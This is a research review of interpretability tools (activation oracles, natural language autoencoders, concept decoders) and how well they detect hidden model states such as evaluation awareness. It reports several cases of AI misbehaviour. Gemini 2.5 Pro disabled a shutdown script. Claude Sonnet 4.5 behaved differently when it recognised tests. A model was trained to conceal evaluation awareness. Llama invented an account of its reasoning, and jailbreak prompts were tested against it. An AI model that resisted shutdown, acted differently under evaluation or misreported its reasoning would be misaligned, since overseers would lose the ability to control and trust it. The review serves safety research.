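In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create the missing label. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention evaluations or the symbol in its written reasoning. Whether § appears in the final answer indicates whether the model took the prompt for a test.

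How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the researchers tell the model about its situation. It appeared in over 99% of answers on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and truthfulness, but in fewer than 1% when the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation. Without such a statement, the symbol appeared mostly when the prompt looked like an exam question. It was much rarer on most of the safety tests, including some where the original Qwen had expressed suspicion about the purpose of a request.

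The researchers then tried to predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. They used ten linear probes, 22 scores from the Jacobian lens (a relative of the logit lens that replaces the remaining layers with an averaged linear map), and an activation oracle, which they asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. All these methods were built from the original Qwen, so they could not have learned what the symbol meant.

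| Best version of each method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The activations come from just before the model starts its reasoning. WildChat consists of real conversations with chatbots, and the other three are sets of test prompts. No method did well on all four, and on Triggers none clearly beat chance. The table also makes the methods look somewhat better than they are, because it shows the version of each method with the best median. The untrained copy of Qwen reached a median of 0.580 when the researchers chose its best version the same way, so oracle training added little.

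A detector could score well on the BBH set by picking up on the wording of the prompts, without detecting anything about the model's belief. The prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so their results don't contradict those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The tasks also differ in difficulty. The NLA experiments compare groups of transcripts, and a measure can separate two groups while being wrong about many individual cases. The model organism lets researchers score a method on each prompt.

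The label also has weaknesses. The model might recognize a test only partway through its reasoning, after the point where the detectors work best. The symbol is itself a kind of statement, as the researchers acknowledge, so the awareness isn't entirely hidden. They also trained only one such model. An obvious next experiment would be to train an NLA on the original Qwen3.5-27B and check whether the NLA's descriptions predict the symbol.

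### Designing a stronger test

The best guide to a more convincing test is related research on whether a model that explains its own answer reuses the information that produced it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions that began with an expert endorsing a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations.

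Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented which option the expert had named, then intervened on it while the model was explaining its answer. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the named option with an $R^2$ of 0.95. In all three runs, intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect apparently had nothing to do with which option the expert had named.

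The reward experiment on Opus compared the edit with a random vector, so it may have the same problem. Vectors that come from subtracting one rebuilt activation from another might disturb the model more than random ones do, whatever the text says. A better control would be an equally large edit that has nothing to do with reward. Writing $E$ for the change in behaviour, Eftekharizadeh's rule is to count only the difference:

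$$\text{specificity} = E_{\text{target}} - E_{\text{control}}$$

In a hypothetical example, if the change to "penalty" raised the share of odd answers by 40 percentage points and an unrelated edit raised it by 28, only the 12-point difference would support the description.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a low-effort way to decide which claims to test. Researchers edit a characterizing clause in the explanation and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they mark the clause as unverified. If it does, they steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the clause implies. This is useful for screening, but it still relies on the reconstructor.

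In a stronger test, the researchers would write down what should happen if the description is true, along with the layer, the strength of the intervention and the threshold for success, before seeing any results. They would do the same for an equally specific rival description, because a description can easily outperform ones written for unrelated activations. In the reward example, reversing the information about reward should produce more odd numbers if the NLA's description is true, but should have no effect if a rival description is true and the state merely marks the end of a piece of code.

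Researchers could compute the intervention without the NLA. They could run the target model on many prompts that differ only in whether the formula rewards or penalizes even numbers, and use the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. The reconstructor then couldn't introduce the predicted behaviour into the model.

The researchers would compare this direction with a random one and with one computed from the same prompts with shuffled labels. They would also measure how much each intervention changes the activation. Eftekharizadeh found that directions of the same length can change the activation by different amounts, which is one reason the only result in that study to pass its control remains ambiguous. They would run the final test once, on prompts they had not used to choose the layer or the strength.

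To check whether an interpreter can detect a model's belief that it is being tested, researchers also need to know whether the model holds that belief. Denamganaï suggests inducing the internal state by steering the model in one of two directions while keeping the transcript the same, then asking the interpreter which state the model is in. The researchers would also need separate evidence that the steering produced the intended state, such as what the model writes next.

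A negative result would still be hard to interpret, because the model might use the information through another layer or through several tokens at once, as may have happened with the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Eftekharizadeh therefore takes a failed control to mean that the model's use of the information is "not established" for the pathway tested, not that the model ignores it.

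## Is the result understanding, or a second opaque model?

An auditor who uses an activation oracle to interpret a model relies on a second network that nobody understands either. Suppose the oracle's answer is that the model refused a request because it was worried about legal liability. The oracle, which has another 8 billion weights, doesn't show which part of the activation led to that answer or what algorithm the target model ran to reach its refusal. Even if the oracle were always right, the auditor would have reliable statements about the target model but wouldn't understand either network.

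Karvonen and colleagues, who build interpreters called activation oracles, concede that these "trade mechanistic understanding for simpler 'black-box interpretability'". A user can't trace an answer to the mechanism behind it, or combine many answers into an account of how the studied model works.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise call the verbalizer a black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation. A probe's score, by contrast, is a sum with one term for each number in the activation. If the probe's weights are $(2, -1, 0)$ and the activation is $(3, 1, 5)$, the score is $6 - 1 + 0 = 5$. The first number adds 6, the second subtracts 1, and the third has no effect. A verbalizer passes the activation through dozens of layers, so its output can't be broken down this way.

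They worry most that a verbalizer could "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". For example, an activation might hold only that a question concerns the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the verbalizer worked out "Austin" itself, it would describe a step that the target model had not taken. They speculate that reading a single activation leaves less room for this than questioning a model that can see the whole conversation.

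They also think an NLA may be able to read information stored in more complicated ways than simpler tools can, since probes and sparse autoencoders look for information along straight directions in the activation. But an NLA reads one point in the computation at a time, so it could show that Opus 4.6 had already reached 491 before calling the rigged tool, but not how the model did the arithmetic.

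People trust many instruments they don't understand, as long as someone has checked the readings. It is reasonable to trust an interpreter network in the same way on questions with known answers. That reasoning is much less help for a claim that a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody has a second reading to compare.

### A list between the activation and the answer

*Predictive Concept Decoders* partly answers the objection by making half of the interpreter simple enough to inspect. Researchers at Transluce split the interpreter into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each activation into a short list of active concepts. The decoder must use only that list to answer questions about what the target model is doing or will do.

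The target model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the encoder reads its layer 15. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in activation space. It scores all of them against the activation $a$, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the concept directions, $b$ is a learned offset for each concept, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the scores that are kept back into a vector for the decoder. If there were four concepts and only the two largest scores were kept, scores of 3.1, 0.2, 1.7 and −0.5 would become 3.1, 0, 1.7 and 0. The decoder would receive 3.1 times the first concept's vector plus 1.7 times the third's.

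The encoder is in effect a bank of probes that keeps only the 16 highest-scoring concepts, so anyone can check why a concept was kept. It isn't given the question, so an auditor's wording can't affect which concepts it keeps. The decoder, however, is as opaque as any other interpreter. It is a copy of Llama with a LoRA, and it takes the encoded vectors as input in place of word vectors, as in LIT.

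The list can also be long, because the encoder keeps 16 concepts per token. A message of 50 tokens can produce up to 800 entries, each with its own strength.

### How the two halves learn

Most of the training needs no labels. The researchers cut web text into 48-token passages and divide each into three parts of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two parts, the encoder processes the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The encoder and decoder train together, so the encoder learns to keep concepts that help with prediction.

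As in context prediction, the decoder learns from the web page's own text. The researchers expected that training it to match Llama's predictions instead would work better. The results were similar but slightly worse, and the concepts' interpretability leveled off earlier in training.

In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts also stopped appearing on any list. The researchers fixed this by tracking which concepts had been absent for the last million tokens. For each new activation, they took the 500 absent concepts that came closest to matching it and nudged them towards it. This kept over 90% of the dictionary in use.

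They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions, using the dataset that Choi and colleagues built from Llama's assumptions about its users. They held out gender and age for testing. Half the training examples were still web text, so that the decoder would not forget what it had learned.

Like a sparse autoencoder's entries, the concepts have no names, so an automated system describes each one from the passages on which it is most active. A second model receives only the description and predicts how active the concept will be on new passages. The concept's interpretability score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. The decoder works with the vectors rather than the descriptions, and the vectors may carry information that the descriptions leave out.

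Some descriptions are clear, such as one about the words "purse" and "handbag", but others need interpretation. In one test, the system prompt implied that the user was a man, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The descriptions of the concepts the researchers list as relevant are about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader can guess that these names stand for maleness, but then the reader is doing part of the explaining.

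### More data helps, up to a point

The researchers trained versions on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. The interpretability score and the coverage score both rose with more data. Coverage measures how well the best single concept can detect an attribute such as marital status. Both scores began to level off at around 100 million tokens, which is a small amount of text by the standards of language models.

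Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same data did not level off in the same way. With 50 active entries, they did worse than the new encoder when trained on fewer than 36 million tokens and better when trained on more. To find the cause, the researchers trained hybrid sparse autoencoders to preserve Llama's output when the reconstruction replaced the original activation, rather than to reproduce the activation itself. The hybrids levelled off too, so the cause is probably the prediction objective and not the decoder. The researchers suggest that prediction may be too easy a task to keep improving the encoder.

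The decoder's answers to questions also improved. From 36 million tokens on, it was about as accurate on the held-out user attributes as a LatentQA interpreter that reads the full activations. Replacing the encoder with a ready-made sparse autoencoder gave poor results, so the encoder apparently has to be trained together with the decoder.

### Jailbreaks, hints and injected concepts

The researchers picked the 72-million-token version for three harder tests. The first used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. They applied three known jailbreaks to 50 dangerous requests and gave the decoder Llama's activations from the prompt alone. They then asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about, and counted an answer as a success if it showed awareness of the dangerous request.

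On a trick that hides the request in a story about a dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time, while LatentQA and all the ways of asking Llama itself stayed below 30%. On the most complicated trick, the decoder did badly when given the 16-concept list. Replacing the list with the raw activations more than tripled its success rate, even though it had never trained on such inputs. The decoder began to recognize this trick only at around 72 million tokens of training.

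In the second test, Llama had to give prime numbers far down the sequence, such as the 9,973rd, and the message included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make one up, such as "clever math and a dash of computational magic". The decoder reported the hint far more often. Again, the version without the list did best, LatentQA was close behind, and the version with the list had some success only after 72 million tokens.

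Text inversion could explain much of both results, because the dangerous request and the hint are in the prompt. Llama receives the same prompt, so a better control would be a capable language model that reads it but isn't affected by the trick. The question about hints also mentions shortcuts, so without matching prompts that contain no hint, we can't tell how much the decoder was inclined to say yes anyway.

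The third test is more convincing. The researchers took the activations from a message that contained only "Hi.", added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The decoder named the right one much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although it had never been trained on altered activations. The message gave no hint of the concept, so the information must have come from the added vector. With more training, the version with the list caught up with the version without it.

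The concept list did less well on its own. Among the 16 dictionary entries closest to each injected vector, both the new encoder and a standard sparse autoencoder reliably had at least one related to the concept, but the sparse autoencoder had more. The researchers conclude that standard sparse autoencoders may still provide the best dictionary for studying activations.

### Enough to predict, or a true account?

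The list is mainly useful for checking answers that are hard to verify. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts" and "circumstances of responsibility". The researchers take this as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in Llama's activations.

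The evidence is weaker than 48 out of 50 makes it seem. The concept's description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on much ordinary text. The concept was active in nearly every case, but the decoder mentioned liability in only half, so the concept doesn't explain when the decoder gives that answer. The requests were also mostly about crimes, which would make any reader think of the law, and the question offered "itself" as one of two possible answers.

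Even a much cleaner match would leave a gap, because a list can be enough to predict a decision without containing the reason for it. Suppose a model refuses whenever it registers harm, $H$, and that harm and legal trouble, $L$, always occur together in the training text. A list with room for one concept could carry $L$ alone and predict every refusal:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid L = 1) = 1$$

But if a researcher removed $L$ from the activations and left $H$ in place, the model would still refuse:

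$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \mathrm{do}(L = 0),\, H = 1) = 1$$

$\mathrm{do}(L = 0)$ means setting $L$ to zero by intervention, rather than finding a case where it is already zero. The training objective doesn't distinguish the two concepts, because both predict equally well.

The hybrid sparse autoencoders come somewhat closer to a causal test, because their reconstruction is fed back into Llama. If Llama's output stays the same, the listed concepts were enough for Llama to produce it. The predictive decoder shows only that the listed concepts were enough for a different network, which has all of Llama's knowledge and can use it to fill in what the concepts leave out.

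The second audit has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time when asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. In earlier work, Meng and colleagues had found date-related neurons that contribute to this error, and suppressing them corrected it. Presumably Llama was processing 9.11 partly as a date. But the evidence that dates matter to the error comes from suppressing the neurons. Although the list of active concepts is consistent with that finding, it could not have established it.

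The bottleneck therefore partly resolves the objection. An auditor can see the list of concepts the decoder worked from, and could delete one and ask again to find out whether the answer depended on it. This would test only the decoder, and finding out whether Llama depends on the same concept requires intervening on Llama. The bottleneck also has a drawback, since the versions that did best on hints and on the hardest jailbreak had no list to inspect.

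### Three views of what to aim for

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Predictive Concept Decoders*, wants to train assistants that do interpretability from start to finish. People would ask the questions, and the assistant would hold most of the detailed understanding. The paper proposes choosing training tasks whose results researchers can verify. For instance, an agent could receive a description of a behaviour and choose which of a model's neurons to switch off, with a reward for changing that behaviour and a penalty for changing others. The paper claims that if an assistant is good at such a task, "its competence implies understanding", because it must have learned something true about the model's internal structure.

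This holds better for switching off neurons than for predicting behaviour. An interpreter can often predict behaviour by recovering the prompt or by working out what it would do itself, as did the copies that predicted patching results without seeing the activation. Picking the right neurons in either of these ways is much harder, but even when an interpreter picks them correctly, the understanding belongs to the assistant.

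The paper treats the decoder as a "(very rough) proxy for the human". If a person took the decoder's place, the encoder would have to learn concepts that people find useful. A better encoder might also express how concepts relate. The current one can list "lend", "Alice" and "Bob" as active but has no explicit way to record who lent to whom.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes why his team at Google DeepMind no longer has reverse-engineering whole networks as its main aim. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team instead works on problems it considers critical to making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. On this view, whether an interpreter is opaque matters less than whether it beats simpler methods on a good test.

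That makes the choice of test crucial. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to keeping tools such as activation oracles while judging them by a chosen downstream metric. The history of LatentQA gives some reason for concern, since LIT's lead over probes looked impressive until a text-only reader matched its score. Nanda's team acknowledges the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It would do well on a test full of admissions and fail against a careful liar. Still, a better test exposed the problem with LIT, and a pragmatist would propose better tests as the remedy.

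In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He points to progress in finding circuits (connected parts of a network that together carry out a task) that are simpler and more rigorously faithful than before. He argues that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to find out what is going on.

### What a mechanism adds to a reliable answer

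These views differ most clearly on what knowing a mechanism lets a person do that a reliable answer does not. In many practical cases, knowing the mechanism adds little. When early versions of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, the researchers needed a good lead to the faulty training data, and knowing how the model represents Russian would not have changed what they had to look for.

Nanda's team investigated one case without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that the shutdown did, and the model then always complied.

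People can also change a model's behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of how the model recognizes a test.

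A mechanism matters more when nobody can establish that the answer is reliable. Suppose an interpreter correctly answers 300 questions in a row about planted secrets. If its error rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The result is therefore good evidence of an error rate below 1% on questions of the same kind. It is little evidence that the interpreter would reveal an aim that a model picked up by itself and has learned to hide, and another 300 planted secrets wouldn't help much. An auditor who calls the answer reliable in such a case is assuming what they most need to find out.

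Someone who knew the mechanism could reason about cases that nobody has tested. If an auditor traced every route by which today's date could affect a model's output and found that none led to its decisions about security, they could conclude, without testing every date, that none would set off an attack. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises the possibility that ambitious work could yield such guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what the pragmatic equivalent would be.

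A trained interpreter doesn't seem able to guarantee that a network has no route to a given behaviour, but ambitious reverse-engineering can't guarantee this today either. Ruling out a route takes a complete map of the network, though a partial map can show that one exists. Anthropic's tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and Nanda's team regards near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach. The case for Gao's programme therefore rests mostly on what it might eventually make possible. That seems enough to justify some researchers pursuing it, but not to justify an auditor refusing an interpreter's help now.

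The difference between mechanisms and answers would also shrink if interpreters improved enough. An interpreter that could correctly predict the result of any intervention would give people access to the mechanism one question at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope for something like this, a general model that could identify which earlier tokens shaped an activation or predict the result of a patching experiment. Researchers could check a sample of its predictions by running the experiments. They would still have to think of the right questions, and even many correct predictions might never give them a principle they could apply to a different model.

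### Guess first, then check

For now, the most practical approach is to generate explanations with an opaque interpreter and and check the important ones with mechanistic methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this workflow based on the rigged-tool case, in which an attribution graph supported the NLA's explanation of where 491 came from. Building a graph for every odd transcript would take far too long, but building one to test a specific guess is manageable.

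This also makes the interpreter's opacity less of a problem, because how a hypothesis was produced doesn't matter much if a separate method can refute it. To test the liability claim about Llama, for example, researchers could remove the legal concept from Llama's activations and see whether refusals fall by more than when they remove an equally active but unrelated concept.

However, mechanistic methods can only confirm an interpreter's claims about information they can detect. If an NLA correctly reads information that a sparse autoencoder can't represent, a check using the autoencoder will fail to confirm a true explanation. And if the interpreter never mentions a secret, the slower mechanistic methods have no claim about it to test.

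## Does more compute make interpreters better, and what work is left to people?

Karvonen and colleagues claim that developers can improve activation oracles "simply by scaling training data quantity and diversity". If so, progress would depend mainly on compute rather than on experts' work. But developers can scale an interpreter by giving it more examples, more varied tasks, more training steps or more weights, and these don't all have the same effect.

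### More examples and more kinds of task

To test their claim, Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on system prompt questions alone, then added classification questions, and then context prediction. They compared these oracles and an untrained model on 12 pairings of a model with a test. The oracles trained on all three did best in 10 pairings and were within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

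Each addition brings more examples as well as a new kind of task, so these results can't show which of the two matters. A further experiment on Qwen3-8B partly separates them:

| Training examples | Questions and answers | Context prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 | Worst on most tests |
| 400,000 | 160,000 | 240,000 | Better on most tests |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | Best overall |

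The two smaller mixtures are the same size, so variety helps even without more data. Increasing the number of examples from 400,000 to a million in the same proportions also helped, although the larger run presumably had more training steps too.

Three runs on one model are too few to predict what ten million examples would do. The benefit of extra data also depends on the model. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on system prompt questions was poor at finding secret words and facts about invented people, and extra data helped a great deal. On the secret-keeping tests for Gemma and Llama, oracles trained on only that small dataset came within the standard error of the best white-box methods.

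More varied training data doesn't always help, either. Training on sparse autoencoder directions modestly improved some classification scores but slightly lowered some audit scores. When Bauer and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, better questions still raised their scores, so better data may meet some of the apparent need for more data.

### More training

Context prediction is the easiest task to scale because any text supplies examples. Bauer and colleagues found that the loss on this task falls very predictably with more training, but they warn that the oracle may be learning surface patterns in text that don't help it answer questions. Most of the improvement on their tests came in the first tenth of training.

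Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a clearer failure when they trained versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before an activation, with training sets ranging from 16,000 to 3 million sequences. They then fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA dataset. On a test about symbols that mark answers in a multiple-choice exam, the versions trained on two and three million sequences produced reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answering the question. The fine-tuning had apparently failed to override the earlier training.

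Training a model first as a natural language autoencoder (NLA) didn't consistently improve its later question answering. Context prediction often worked just as well with less compute, so the researchers don't consider an NLA the most practical starting point for an oracle.

### The price of a better reconstruction

More training does improve an NLA's reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the fraction of variance explained (FVE) grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, $n$:

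$$\text{FVE}(n) \approx a + b \log_2 n$$

Here $b$ is how much FVE rises each time the number of training steps doubles. Suppose $b$ is 0.05 and an NLA reaches an FVE of 0.60 after 1,000 steps. It will then reach 0.65 after 2,000 steps, 0.70 after 4,000 and 0.75 after 8,000. Each gain of 0.05 takes as many steps as all the training before it. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because FVE can't exceed 1.

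A higher FVE may not help an auditor. In Bazzani and Mossing's 500-step runs, the last 400 steps improved only some of the test scores.

They offer three explanations for why an NLA leaves out information, and only the third is a reason to train for longer. First, the activation may not contain the information, in which case more training can't help. For example, they cite a study of predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, didn't improve on predictions made from the transcript alone. Second, the activation may contain the information, but mentioning it may not improve the reconstruction enough to earn a reward. Third, the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. This explanation fits the scores for secret words and injected concepts, which kept rising for most of training.

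An NLA can also reach a high FVE partly by copying the passage. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. This NLA had an FVE of about 0.8, but a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text reached 0.64. The copying didn't clearly hurt the NLA's test scores, but much of the reconstruction could come from text the auditor already has.

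### A larger interpreter

It is harder to tell whether larger interpreters are better. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles with 8 to 70 billion weights, but each oracle reads the model it started from, so a larger oracle also has a larger target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models with different budgets, and they warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of size.

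*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses adapters to let readers of different sizes interpret the same target. Larger readers generally did better, across a range of 0.6 to 72 billion weights. But the questions were about the passage the target had read, and a larger model is probably also better at guessing the rest of a passage from partial information. Repeating the comparison with planted secrets would help show how much of the improvement comes from reading activations better rather than from guessing.

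Adding weights to the adapter did not help. In one design, increasing the number of soft tokens from 8 to 128 made the adapter ten times larger, at about a billion weights, but the loss on held-out data rose from 1.68 to 1.74. A different design with about 240 million weights, combined with a large LoRA on the reader, had the lowest loss, at 1.64.

An interpreter may not need to learn much. The informal write-up *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes an experiment on Qwen3-8B that replaced the oracle's LoRA with trained vectors for each layer. One vector for each of the model's 36 layers would total about 147,000 trained numbers, compared with roughly 175 million in the LoRA. The vectors worked surprisingly well, and performance fell to chance when the oracle received no activations.

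Without any activations, the original LoRA oracle got 60% of yes/no questions about invented people right, when guessing should give 50%. Some of the improvement from oracle training on these questions may be better guessing, which would also make more data look more useful than it is. The write-up covers only one model, so it would be worth running this control without activations on every mixture in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison.

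### What training costs

| Interpreter | Training included | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle for Qwen3-8B | All | 10 H100-hours |
| Oracle for Gemma-2-9B | All | 12 H100-hours |
| Oracle for Llama-3.3-70B | All | 90 H200-hours |
| NLA for Gemma-3-27B | Reinforcement learning only | 576 H100-hours |

The reinforcement stage of Gemma-3-27B's NLA ran on 16 processors for a day and a half and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 48 times as much processor time as Gemma-2-9B's oracle, although Gemma-3-27B has only three times as many weights.

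NLAs take more compute to train than oracles, mainly because the verbalizer has to write its own training text. An oracle learns from an answer that already exists, and can process the whole answer at once. A verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, one token at a time, and the reconstructor then processes every description. Bazzani and Mossing's standard run had 500 steps, each using 256 activations with eight descriptions per activation, for a total of about a million descriptions.

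At a rental price of, say, $3 per processor-hour, the 8B oracle would cost about $30 to train and the reinforcement stage of the 27B NLA about $1,700. Both are small compared with a researcher's salary, though development also involves failed runs and repeated runs with different settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training NLAs may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

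### What reading costs

For long transcripts, using an NLA can be a bigger problem than training it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes

$$10{,}000 \times 500 = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The descriptions of a single transcript come to roughly 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read them. The researchers consider describing every token practical only up to about 10,000 tokens. They also rule out running an NLA on everything a model writes during reinforcement learning, though a probe or sparse autoencoder might be fast enough.

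An auditor can shorten the output by describing fewer activations. Describing a sample of 50 tokens reduces the output to 25,000 tokens, but can easily miss something that appears only briefly. Averaging each block of 64 neighbouring activations, as Bazzani and Mossing's method allows, would require 157 descriptions, or about 78,500 tokens at the same length per description. But averaging can hide a brief signal, so the auditor has to guess in advance how long the signal lasts.

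Activation oracles take much less compute to use because they can process many activations at once and produce answers of a few words, but this advantage depends on someone asking the right question.

### What people still do

People must choose the layer, the tokens and the wording of the questions before an interpreter produces anything useful. For each secret-keeping test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand and used a separate set of prompts with known answers to choose the better one. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such set. Developers of NLAs must also choose how strongly to inject the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this setting matters.

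Testing an interpreter takes even more human judgement. To find out whether an NLA can detect invented facts, Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 office tasks that couldn't be completed because information was missing. They kept only those where Qwen3-8B reliably made up the missing information and didn't admit it. For their tests of hidden knowledge, they removed documents that revealed the answer. They also dropped "xylophones" from their list of injected concepts because the vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones.

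These tests can also become obsolete. The tests of hidden knowledge work only on models that can't reliably find the facts in the text on their own, so Bazzani and Mossing expect researchers to need new tests for more capable models.

Language models do most of the grading, but people have to write and check the graders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trouble getting a grader to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from ones that only describe the format of a task. They graded more than 200 descriptions and audit reports by hand to check and tune their graders. Bauer and colleagues advise developers to read the training data and the oracle's answers themselves, because language models are not very good at writing or judging them.

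People also supply theories about the target model and check the interpreter's claims. In one case, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a problem even though its working repeatedly gave 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorized maths problems with wrong answers, and they used an NLA to investigate. When an NLA suggests a new theory, as with the Russian replies, someone still has to search the training data or run another experiment to confirm it.

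### Less work, or different work?

Compute has replaced some expert labour. People can ask an oracle a question without first working out what thousands of dictionary entries mean. Tracing a computation by hand used to take hours, even for a short prompt. In the reward-model audit, a language model did the investigating.

Checking is harder to scale. If a fraction $p$ of an interpreter's leads are true and each takes $h$ hours to check, the average time per confirmed finding is

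$$\frac{h}{p}$$

If a quarter of the leads are true and each check takes three hours, each confirmed finding takes 12 hours of checking. Running the interpreter on ten times as many tokens may produce ten times as many leads, but each finding still takes 12 hours to confirm.

More compute saves checking time only if it makes an interpreter's answers more reliable or faster to check. Sampling several answers can improve reliability. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, someone checking single answers would need about 2.1 checks to find each correct one, but only about 1.1 if they kept just the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This filter also discards many correct answers. The more accurate method that Torrielli and colleagues tested requires someone to write a list of candidate answers.

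So far, compute has automated much of the work of proposing explanations, and people spend more of their effort designing tests and checking claims. This is probably worthwhile for an auditor who has no idea where to start, because even an unreliable lead can save a long search. It is less clear that this reduces the total work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often auditing agents succeeded with and without an NLA, but not how many hours of human work each confirmed finding took.
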